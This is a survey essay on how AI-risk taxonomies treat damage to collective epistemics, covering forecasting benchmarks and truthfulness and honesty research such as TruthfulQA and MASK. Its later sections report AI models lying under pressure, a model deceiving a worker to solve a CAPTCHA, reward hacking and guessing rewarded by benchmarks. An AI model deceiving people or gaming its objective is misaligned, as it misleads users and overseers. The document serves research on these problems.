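# Collective epistemics and societal-scale harms in taxonomies of AI risk

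## Background: collective epistemics and lists of safety problems

Collective epistemics is a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason, correct errors and make decisions based on shared evidence. An AI system can weaken that capacity even when each of its answers, taken alone, is acceptable. Suppose that 101 citizens must settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and that each has a 60 per cent chance of being right on their own. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Suppose they all then follow the same AI adviser, which is right 80 per cent of the time, explains its reasons and admits its uncertainty. Each citizen is now right more often than before, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. Grading the adviser's answers one at a time would not reveal this loss.

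The arithmetic rests on an old result about voting. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgments, explains that majority voting works only if individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. The adviser makes individuals more accurate, but their errors are no longer independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI and crowd forecasting, points out that merely seeing other people's predictions can make a crowd less accurate, and that AI adds a new kind of influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult in private. It also notes that research on forecasting by language models has focused on the models' accuracy and not on whether their errors are correlated.

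Real groups need not do as badly as the imagined citizens. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compared individual and committee accuracy in cancer diagnosis, on cases that everyone judged without AI. In the control group, which never had AI help, individuals averaged 0.778 and committees reached 0.821. Among people who had used AI on fifteen earlier cases, individuals averaged 0.877 and committees reached 0.932. The earlier AI help therefore made committees more accurate, and it also brought them closer to the accuracy that fully independent errors would have given, with a shortfall of 0.026 against 0.053 in the control group. A second AI-assisted group was also more accurate than the control group, but its shortfall was slightly larger, at 0.058. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a group suffers the loss in the opening case, and individual accuracy scores will not show it.

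The verdict on the adviser changes with the unit of analysis, which is whatever a test or threshold applies to, such as one answer, one model, one user or a population. Harm that appears only at the population level is often diffuse. Diffuse harm builds up from many small or individually acceptable contributions, and no single event or actor accounts for it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, compares it to lead in food. The amount in any one meal is imperceptible, but over time the lead damages mental health, and enough of this damage can break institutions that depend on mentally healthy people.

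Critch and Russell use "societal-scale harm" to mean harm to an entire society, including harm to individuals and groups if it is widespread enough. An attack that blacks out a whole country is societal in scale but not diffuse, since it happens at a specific time and has a specific perpetrator. Damage to collective epistemics can be both. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) define these risks as risks to humanity's collective ability to form true beliefs, reason soundly and maintain its sources of information. They trace them to persuasion and manipulation, to people delegating their thinking to AI, and to feedback loops that narrow the ideas on which people and AI systems draw. They add that AI could greatly improve collective reasoning, though not by default. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes the related danger that AI systems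 will produce information faster than people can check it.

### What a taxonomy does for a research field

The headings in a taxonomy of risks matter because once a problem has a name, funders can fund work on it, laboratories can hire for it and reviewers can assess it. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gave the name "negative side effects" to the damage a machine does to things its designer forgot to include in its objective. By 2021, the practical guide *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* could cite a scored, simulated test in which an agent has to cross a space without putting its surroundings into an irreversible state. It could also cite inverse reward design, a training method that treats the stated objective as incomplete and avoids side effects to some degree.

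Such headings stay in use for years. The same guide called the 2016 paper a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long survey, still explained AI safety through that paper's five problems, while noting that a newer agenda defined the field more broadly.

A taxonomy that covers every case is not necessarily a good one. Critch and Russell remark that one could sort all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, and learn nothing. In their view, a taxonomy is useful when it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. By that standard, different taxonomies work well for different risks. For example, suppose somebody uses language models to write millions of political messages, each unremarkable in tone, and spreads them online.

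Sorting **by technical subproblem** groups risks by the machine learning research that might reduce them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses four such headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It mentions social manipulation under monitoring, as one of the uses to which malicious users may eventually put a model. Mass propaganda then becomes an anomaly detection problem, which gives researchers the clear task of building a detector that notices unusual use, triggers a fail-safe and alerts a person. Such a detector is less helpful against propagandists whose requests look ordinary than against those whose requests look strange. This approach also leaves out the messages' effects on their readers.

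A list organised **by kind of harm** includes the effects on readers. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) has headings such as belief homogenisation, epistemic flood and power concentration. The propaganda would presumably go under epistemic flood, alongside cases without ill will, such as thousands of sincere citizens who each let an assistant write their letters to a minister. The weakness is that a machine learning researcher can learn very little from the heading "epistemic flood" about what to build.

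Sorting **by cause or accountability** divides the example among several categories. In Critch and Russell's scheme, propaganda from a government's own system counts as state weaponisation. Misinformation that a company knowingly lets spread as a side effect of seeking profit counts as wilful indifference. If the misinformation comes from tools built by many unconnected groups, with nobody primarily answerable, it counts as diffusion of responsibility. Readers could see the same text in all three cases, but different people would have to change their behaviour.

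The adviser from the opening case is harder to classify than the propaganda because it has no malicious user to detect and its answers would pass an accuracy test. A list of harms would cover it under homogenisation. An accountability scheme would also cover it, probably as a well-meant product that turned out worse than its makers expected. A list of technical subproblems could easily omit it.

### Safety lists before 2021

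*Concrete Problems* is the clearest case of such a list. Amodei and colleagues wanted to move the discussion of AI risk away from speculation about superintelligence and towards problems that researchers could immediately run experiments on. The paper covers only accidents, meaning situations in which a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot.

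| Problem | Source of the failure | Example with the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores the rest of the environment | It knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective contains a loophole | It disables its own vision and so finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | It has to tell rubbish from belongings while rarely asking the owners |
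| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things out | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It uses harsh factory cleaners in an office |

Amodei and colleagues came nearest to collective harm in their discussion of side effects, where they wrote that the real aim is to avoid negative externalities, or costs that fall on others. Yet the remedies they sketched mostly measure the effects of a single agent. One remedy is to penalize the agent for changing its environment. In its crudest form, the penalty is a distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the environment and an initial state. They rejected this version because the agent would then resist every change, including changes that other people make. A better version compares the state the agent brings about with the state that would have followed had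 it stayed passive. If this penalty is applied to each of the adviser's conversations separately, it is close to zero, since one citizen votes a little differently and is more often right. The loss comes from the correlation between the 101 conversations, which cannot be measured by looking at any one of them.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gave a reason for focusing on other problems. It said that systems that only output a recommendation to a human user typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a system that controls an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. Its example of a recommending system was speech recognition, and the judgement was fair for the products of 2016. But an AI adviser with millions of users also only outputs recommendations, and it could do harm on a much larger scale.

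Outside the five problems, Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics, and called research on them urgent and promising. Mass propaganda would have fallen under abuse. The closest entry for an unintended decline in shared reasoning was policy, which covered the economic and social consequences of machine learning. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, later compared the list with real incidents. They found that its vocabulary captured a range of the failures, but that a fuller account needed to include the social setting as well as the machine.

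Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, dropped the assumption of one designer and one machine. They described twenty-nine technical research directions that might make human extinction less likely. They treated the use of AI as delegation from humans to AI systems and classified it by the number of each, with humans listed first. "Single/single" delegation has one human stakeholder and one AI system, and "multi/multi" has many of both. A well-organised institution can count as one stakeholder. They observed that most of the technical work cited as relevant to catastrophic AI risk had dealt with the single/single case.

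Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is that a situation with one party delegating to one AI system is unlikely to last long. Once a party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have a financial reason to sell copies, and other research groups have strong reasons to reproduce its capabilities.

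Critch and Krueger considered the possibility that politics can deal with the many parties when the time comes. They cited the Montreal Protocol in support: countries agreed to ban chemicals that destroy the ozone layer only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. Their counterexample was the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a product of trading algorithms that competing firms were running at the same time. They did not claim to know which precedent AI would follow. They argued for early technical work on multi/multi delegation as a precaution, and labelled that argument a value judgement.

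ARCHES also has two headings that come close to collective epistemics. Under "human enfeeblement", Critch and Krueger considered how people might grow mentally or physically weaker as machines take over their work. They called for agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, so that a widespread decline would be noticed. They noted that much of the existing research on the internet and health was observational rather than experimental, which made it hard to derive good policy from it.

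The other heading, "discourse impairment", concerns people and institutions that fail to assess a danger together because alarmism, party politics, secrecy or an association with science fiction has made it hard to discuss. Critch and Krueger applied it only to discussion of existential risk from AI. They said they had no technical research directions to offer for it and suggested that social science might help. ARCHES did propose technical work on human reasoning, called AI-assisted deliberation, but placed it in the single/single part of the agenda, with one system helping people reach decisions they endorse on reflection.

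In the same year, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) started from society as a whole in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. They defined a society as having "epistemic security" if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. The Alan Turing Institute in London published the report, which grew out of workshops on invented but plausible crises. The term has stayed in use; for example, the think tank Demos has since run a similar exercise with a security centre at the same institute.

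Seger and colleagues described four pressures on a technologically rich democracy. Adversaries and "blunderers", who do damage without meaning to, can interfere with public decisions more easily than before. Abundant information spreads attention thin, which rewards what attracts notice over what is true. Insular communities form quickly and reject challenges to their views. Finally, the technologies that produce and pass on information make it harder to tell which sources deserve trust. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) argued that a society needs more epistemic security as the crises it faces grow, so it can fall short even if its information is as good as it ever was.

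The 2020 report warned against treating epistemic threats as a "laundry list" with a narrow fix for each, because the threats interact and a remedy for one may make another worse. This is sound advice for a government, but it fits poorly with how technical fields make progress. Research on side effects became productive because a small team could isolate the problem and score attempted solutions. The report's seven recommendations include deterring the spread of falsehoods, helping people recognise trustworthy sources, monitoring changes in epistemic systems and building networks of experts. None of them specifies a property of an AI model that a laboratory could train for or test.

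## Improving leaders' decisions as a safety problem, 2021–2022

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that machine learning researchers build AI tools to help political leaders make good decisions in a crisis. The proposal appeared under the heading "Improved Epistemics and Decision Making".

The agenda covers four problems. Robustness research tries to keep models working under attack or in rare and extreme conditions. A self-driving car, for instance, should ignore a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Monitoring research helps operators spot misuse, find hidden functions in a model and know when to trust its output. Alignment research tries to give models objectives that match human values, and to stop them from exploiting flaws in those objectives. Systemic safety research applies machine learning to the setting where people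 use a model, because even a well-built model can fail or be used for the wrong ends if that setting is insecure or turbulent.

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed two kinds of systemic safety work. The first was cybersecurity, since attackers can take control of a model through flaws in the ordinary software around it. The second, which they called speculative, was to improve decisions in government and military command, since these institutions may one day direct the most powerful AI systems.

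### The Cold War argument and the two proposals

Hendrycks and colleagues based their case for treating leaders' decisions as a safety problem on nuclear weapons, a dependable technology that became especially unsafe during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence brought humanity close to catastrophe several times. They expected future crises to be similarly risky as armed forces turn machine learning into weapons. A laboratory could solve robustness, monitoring and alignment and still hand a reliable system to a government that misreads its rival. The analogy shows that bad judgement can make reliable technology dangerous, but it does not show that better information would have improved the judgement, since a leader in a crisis also has to believe the information and act on it.

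The first proposal was machine forecasting. Forecasters assign probabilities to events in the coming months or years, such as an epidemic or a border clash, and score those probabilities against what happens. They must combine information from many different sources. A machine might process more of this information, faster and without partisan bias. Researchers could test such a machine on pivotal historical events, giving it only data from before each event.

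The second proposal was a system that raises crucial considerations, the questions and factors that its users might otherwise overlook. Unlike a forecast, which refines the estimate of a known risk, such a system might identify a new one. If a rival moved troops, for example, it could find similar episodes and report how often they led to war. Later versions might suggest alternatives and describe their trade-offs. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted both tools to make rash decisions and unintended escalation less likely.

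The forecasting proposal included a warning. People would have to use an accurate tool cautiously to avoid over-relying on it, and its designers would have to present the data in a way that did not encourage risk-taking. The proposal cited work on risk compensation, the tendency of people to behave less carefully when a safety measure protects them. For example, a general with an excellent forecasting system might gamble more often than one without it.

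In their section on monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues added that people who cannot tell when to trust a model may "unduly defer" to it. They proposed calibrating models, so that when a model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains 70 per cent of the time. Calibration would help a minister decide how much weight to give a forecast, but a cabinet whose members all consult the same forecaster would still face the problem of the 101 citizens.

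### Who the agenda was meant to help

This plan would use AI to remedy poor judgement by political leaders and command centres, and it hardly mentions the public. Apart from the warning about over-reliance, it leaves out the possibility that AI itself might damage people's reasoning.

Elsewhere in the agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues discussed problems that affect ordinary users. They suggested training models not to spread misinformation, noted that some platforms had maximised clicks and unintentionally addicted many users, and wondered how people should act if many spent most of their time chatting with compelling bots. But they treated these as problems of truthful output, flawed objectives and unsettled values, and did not propose research on how well a population reasons.

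They wrote that they "strongly support" research on AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, but reviewed only papers that outline paths towards safe machine learning systems. They also called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment, but kept to empirical machine learning because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers. Their list of systemic safety topics was open to additions, and they named auditing tools for regulators as a possible one. A project on public reasoning could also have been added, but the agenda did not include one.

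### Wider hazards in 2022

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applied the idea to existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Two of its eight speculative hazards concern human thinking in general. "Eroded epistemics" is a decline in humanity's rationality that a flood of misinformation or highly persuasive AI could cause. It might undermine collective decisions, radicalise individuals and weaken agreement about what is real. The other is "enfeeblement", the decline in human abilities that Critch and Krueger also listed. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest it could leave people unable to govern themselves.

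Hendrycks and Mazeika had now included damage to collective epistemics as a hazard in a technical safety document, but their remedies were narrower than the hazard. They proposed methods for detecting dishonest AI, since many forms of persuasion are dishonest. They also proposed "ML for improving epistemics", their name for the 2021 proposal, which they still defined as improving the decisions of political leaders. This would directly reach only a few people, although eroded epistemics would affect everyone.

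Their remedies for enfeeblement were AI that helps clarify human values, AI that makes better moral decisions and AI that avoids gaining power. None of these would show whether people's skills were declining. Critch and Krueger had called for measures of such decline two years earlier.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also rated each research area from one to three. They gave the epistemics area two for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. They therefore considered it a fairly important problem that few people were working on and where progress was possible, but they still called it "tentative".

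### The objection from general capabilities

The reason they gave for this caution was that the work might have capabilities externalities that are difficult to avoid. These are side effects of safety research that make models more powerful in general. If a team raises a model's score on a safety test and nothing else about the model changes, the model is safer. If the team raised the score by making the model more intelligent overall, the effect on safety is unclear, because a more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

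Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advised researchers to measure any gains on both the safety test and ordinary tests of ability, and to improve the balance between them. They saw no need for safety researchers to advance general ability, since the rest of the field was already doing so.

Forecasting does badly by this standard. In a questionnaire for authors, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a project advances any of a long list of general goals, starting with "general prediction". The list also includes reasoning, researching and models' access to the internet, all useful to a machine forecaster.

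### The record of machine forecasting

Zou, Xiao and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested the forecasting proposal in the same year and gave safety as one of their motives. Their paper, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), introduced Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments. They added more than 200 gigabytes of news articles, sorted by date, so that a model could use only news from before the outcome. The best model answered 65 per cent of true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 92 per cent for the human crowd's final forecasts.

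Paper titles had become more confident by 2024, when Halawi and colleagues published *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* and *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* also appeared.

When a model is tested on past events, its training data may contain the answers. ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark, avoids this problem by asking about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases of economic statistics and other data.

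ForecastBench results often appear as Brier scores. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that two countries will sign a ceasefire by June, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they sign and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they do not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

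The rule discourages false confidence. If the true chance of a ceasefire is 80 per cent, a forecaster who says 80 per cent can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who claims to be certain of a ceasefire can expect a worse score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081, where lower is better. The gap is roughly that between always giving 68 per cent to the actual outcome and always giving it 72 per cent. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. It published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026.

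That claim is open to dispute. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but a live contest would certainly be better evidence. Dominus (2026) examined the questions from prediction markets, for which forecasters receive the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it. Anyone who copied the price would have outscored those 442, so parity on these questions is weak evidence of independent judgement in either people or machines.

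In live forecasting contests, people and machines answer the same new questions. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winning bot, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup only tests forecasts up to four months ahead.

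Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the professionals had won by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from a tie. They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could pass its professionals by mid-2027.

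### Testing the objection

This record supports part of the objection, since forecasting skill rose with general capability. Hindustan Times attributes much of the improvement to a handful of companies scaling up language models. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasters. Much of the gain would therefore have come without any safety research, so it does not count as a safety achievement by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard.

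They feared, though, that work on forecasting would make models more powerful in general, and these results show little sign of that. The cup-winning bot cost too little to have advanced general capabilities much. Training the largest models directly on forecasting questions would be a stronger test and might give a different result.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended calibration as a target because it can improve greatly with little change in accuracy, and Autocast provides an example. Zou and colleagues compared models that learned from outcomes alone with models that also learned from the crowd's daily forecasts. The largest outcome-only model had a calibration error of 40 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for its crowd-trained counterpart and 8 per cent for the crowd itself. The largest models of the two kinds had similar overall accuracy, scoring 40.6 and 40.1 out of a possible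 100. The models also differed in design, so the crowd's forecasts may not account for all of the improvement in calibration.

### From forecasts to decisions

None of these contests tests whether leaders decide better with a machine forecast than without one. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, argues that producing accurate forecasts may now be easier than working out how to use them. A government usually wants to know what will happen if it adopts a policy, such as how cutting police budgets would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts thought in late 2026 that AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions.

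The early customers of AI forecasting start-ups also differ from those Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Preseen says hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy, though Mantic, another start-up, has worked for the British government.

The proposal for systems that raise crucial considerations is harder to assess. The organisers of the Metaculus Cup supply the questions, so a bot can win without identifying anything its users had overlooked. Mantic's cofounder says the most advanced models can now formulate their own questions about the future, but neither the cup nor ForecastBench measures whether those questions are worth asking.

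## Truthful and honest models, 2021–2026

The truthfulness of a language model matters to everyone who asks it a question, while machine forecasters would mainly serve a few decision-makers. Between 2021 and 2026, technical safety research addressed public knowledge mainly through work on truthfulness, partly because truthfulness suited the field's methods. Researchers can score a model one answer at a time by comparing its statements with the facts, and a laboratory can train for truthfulness because it is a property of the model. Researchers cannot measure a society's ability to correct its errors by scoring individual answers, and laboratories cannot train for it because it is not a property of a model.

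A truthful model makes statements that match the facts, while an honest model makes statements that match what it represents as true. Suppose a model has learned that a bridge opened in 1932, when it really opened in 1934. If the model tells a tourist 1932, its answer is honest but false. If it says 1934 because the tourist board told it to, while still representing 1932 as the real date, its answer is true but dishonest.

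### A standard for AI statements

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed that society hold AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than it applies to people. They worried about personalised lies on a large scale. A human author can reach millions of readers only by giving them all the same text, but a conversational system could tell each person the falsehood they are most likely to believe. It could also tell experts the truth and lie only to people who know little about the subject, so nobody able to spot the falsehood would see it.

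They defined three properties, each of which has to hold for any statement S:

- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then it believes S.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is truthful. A system that never states or believes anything also has all three properties, so developers have to aim for useful answers as well.

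Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as the standard because honesty is harder to check. An inspector would have to establish what a system believes, and a developer could evade inspection by building a system too opaque for anyone to tell. Rewarding honesty can also give a system false beliefs. If training rewards an AI sales assistant both for honesty and for calling an unreliable car reliable, the assistant may come to believe that the car is reliable. It would then pass an honesty test while still misleading customers.

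No system can avoid every falsehood, so the proposed standard prohibits only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could have recognised as such. Repeating a well-supported claim that later turns out to be wrong is not negligent. Adjudicators would not have to prove a motive or trace any harm, and the standard would become stricter as the technology improved.

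On disputed questions, the standard would penalise overconfidence. Economists disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, so a flat statement that minimum wages do not could count as negligent. The same view would meet the standard if the system added that many people interpret the evidence differently.

Certifiers would apply the standard to a system before its release, and adjudicators would apply it to statements that users challenged afterwards. A certifier would have to make sure that the company deployed the system it had submitted, and an adjudicator would need a record of each statement and its context. Evans and colleagues left open whether governments, companies or decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia should do this work.

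They expected society to benefit considerably. People would be deceived less and could safely rely on more of what AI systems told them. Voters would have more accurate beliefs about candidates and policies, which democracies need, as Seger and colleagues had also argued. But this benefit would depend on truthful systems being present in most places where citizens get their information, and probably on those systems addressing controversial subjects.

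The standard is also most dangerous on controversial subjects, since whoever applies it controls what AI systems may present as true. Evans and colleagues compared the worst outcome to the "Ministry of Truth" in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government might appoint sympathetic adjudicators, and if later adjudicators treated their rulings as precedents, the bias could outlast the government. Their main suggested safeguard was to let AI systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats. They also suggested having several adjudicating bodies, though this would create more bodies that interest groups might capture.

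The caveats weaken the standard where voters most need it, because a propagandist's system could add them and continue as before. Evans and colleagues partly answered this problem by arguing that many settled facts bear on unsettled questions. A system may be unable to predict the effects of a minimum wage, but it can accurately report what surveys of economists have found.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a test of truthfulness that any laboratory can run. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories including health, law and politics, were written to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false claims that a model makes because people often make them in the text it learned from.

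Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly. They tested these on the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and discarded the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

For TruthfulQA, Lin, Hilton and Evans judged the models' answers themselves. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. Because "No comment" met that standard, they also scored whether each answer was informative. Human judging is expensive, so they trained a smaller GPT-3 model to predict their judgements, and it matched them on 90 to 96 per cent of answers from models it had not seen in training.

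The best model gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, which made up 21 per cent of the model's answers and 87 per cent of the person's. The human figures come from a single participant who answered 250 of the questions.

Larger models were generally less truthful in tests by Lin and colleagues. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. The researchers suggested that larger models learn their training text better, including its superstitions.

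Another possible explanation for the larger models' worse results on TruthfulQA was that the questions' wording confused GPT-3. But TruthfulQA found the same pattern in a second family of models, which had not been used to select questions. It also tested versions of the questions with one to three words changed to make them ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that even larger models reversed the earlier trend with size, and that most leading models now score highly on truthfulness benchmarks, so TruthfulQA does little to distinguish them. Its questions and answers have also been public since 2021, and newer models may have been trained on them. Lin and colleagues themselves warned that a good score would not show that a model was truthful in long articles or extended conversations.

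### Honesty under pressure

Ren, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It has 1,500 examples, each based on a proposition, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The researchers first give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement boasting that hardly anyone in the country is poor. They then ask the model about the proposition several times in neutral terms, and treat a consistent answer as its belief.

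A second language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. A false belief lowers the model's score for accuracy but not for honesty. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result 86.4 per cent of the time.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of pressure in MASK, including prompts to invent statistics, stand by an earlier falsehood, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and write disinformation on request.

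Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, because they often gave evasive answers. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates do not describe the systems of late 2026.

The relation between honesty and capability will probably matter for longer than the individual scores. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but also to lie more often (rank correlation with honesty −0.60). Honesty is therefore a good target by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard for safety research, because developers cannot improve it simply by making models more capable.

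Developers have sometimes blurred the distinction between a model's honesty and its capabilities. Ren and colleagues cite a 2023 Anthropic document that defined honesty tests as checking whether a model gives accurate, factual information. A more knowledgeable model would do better on such tests even if it lied just as often. They also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a safety report that describes how the model pretended to be visually impaired to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. That case shows that the model could deceive someone, but not how often it would.

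MASK's definition of lying is open to dispute. In some examples the model deceives its user. In others it follows the user's instructions and writes something that would deceive other people, which a critic could call misuse rather than dishonesty, though public knowledge suffers in both cases. The definition also covers only explicit falsehoods, so leaving out an important fact does not count as lying.

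### Rewards for guessing

A model that guesses can also state a falsehood without lying. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns the patterns in a large body of text. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn, but some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. Roughly speaking, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate at telling the two kinds apart.

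For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they estimate that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) already contained a related result, but it did not allow for answers such as "I don't know".

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a correct answer scores one point and any other response scores zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

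They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn zero, but a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right could then expect this score for answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 60 per cent confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so the model should say "I don't know". At 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer.

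Kalai and colleagues want the best-known benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. They show that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, but not how much models would improve under the new scoring. That depends partly on how closely developers train their models to suit the benchmarks.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Google, describes hallucinations as persistent and models as often overconfident. It calls existing factuality tests essential but insufficient, because most use fixed sets of questions while AI agents increasingly search for new information. For instance, an agent that learns of a new pope should also update what it says about the Catholic Church's views.

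### Five true statements

Suppose a town lowered its speed limit two years ago and is about to vote on whether to keep the change. A resident asks an AI assistant whether the roads have become safer, and it replies with five facts:

1. There were more road injuries in the second year of the new limit than in the first.
2. Injuries on Mill Road have doubled since the limit changed.
3. A cyclist died in a collision within a month of the change.
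4. Most drivers in a survey said that the new limit had not made them slow down.
5. Complaints about dangerous overtaking have risen by half.

All five statements are true, and the resident concludes that the roads have become more dangerous. In fact, the town had about 40 road injuries a year under the old limit, and has had 24 and then 26 under the new one. Injuries on Mill Road rose from one to two.

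| Proposed by | What the test checks | Result for the assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Whether a statement is negligently false | No violation |
| Lin and colleagues | Whether an answer asserts anything false, and whether it is informative | Truthful and informative |
| Ren and colleagues | Whether a statement contradicts the model's belief | No lie |
| Kalai and colleagues | Whether the model answers correctly when it is confident enough | Full marks |

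Evans and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They wanted AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but left this out of the standard because it was hard to define precisely. They suggested that users ask follow-up questions instead. The resident could ask, "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?" A truthful assistant would have to say yes or arouse suspicion by declining to answer.

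This remedy turns a misleading selection of facts into a question with a true or false answer. But it depends on the user being suspicious enough to ask, and the resident has no obvious reason to be. Someone who reads the same five facts in a leaflet cannot ask the assistant anything.

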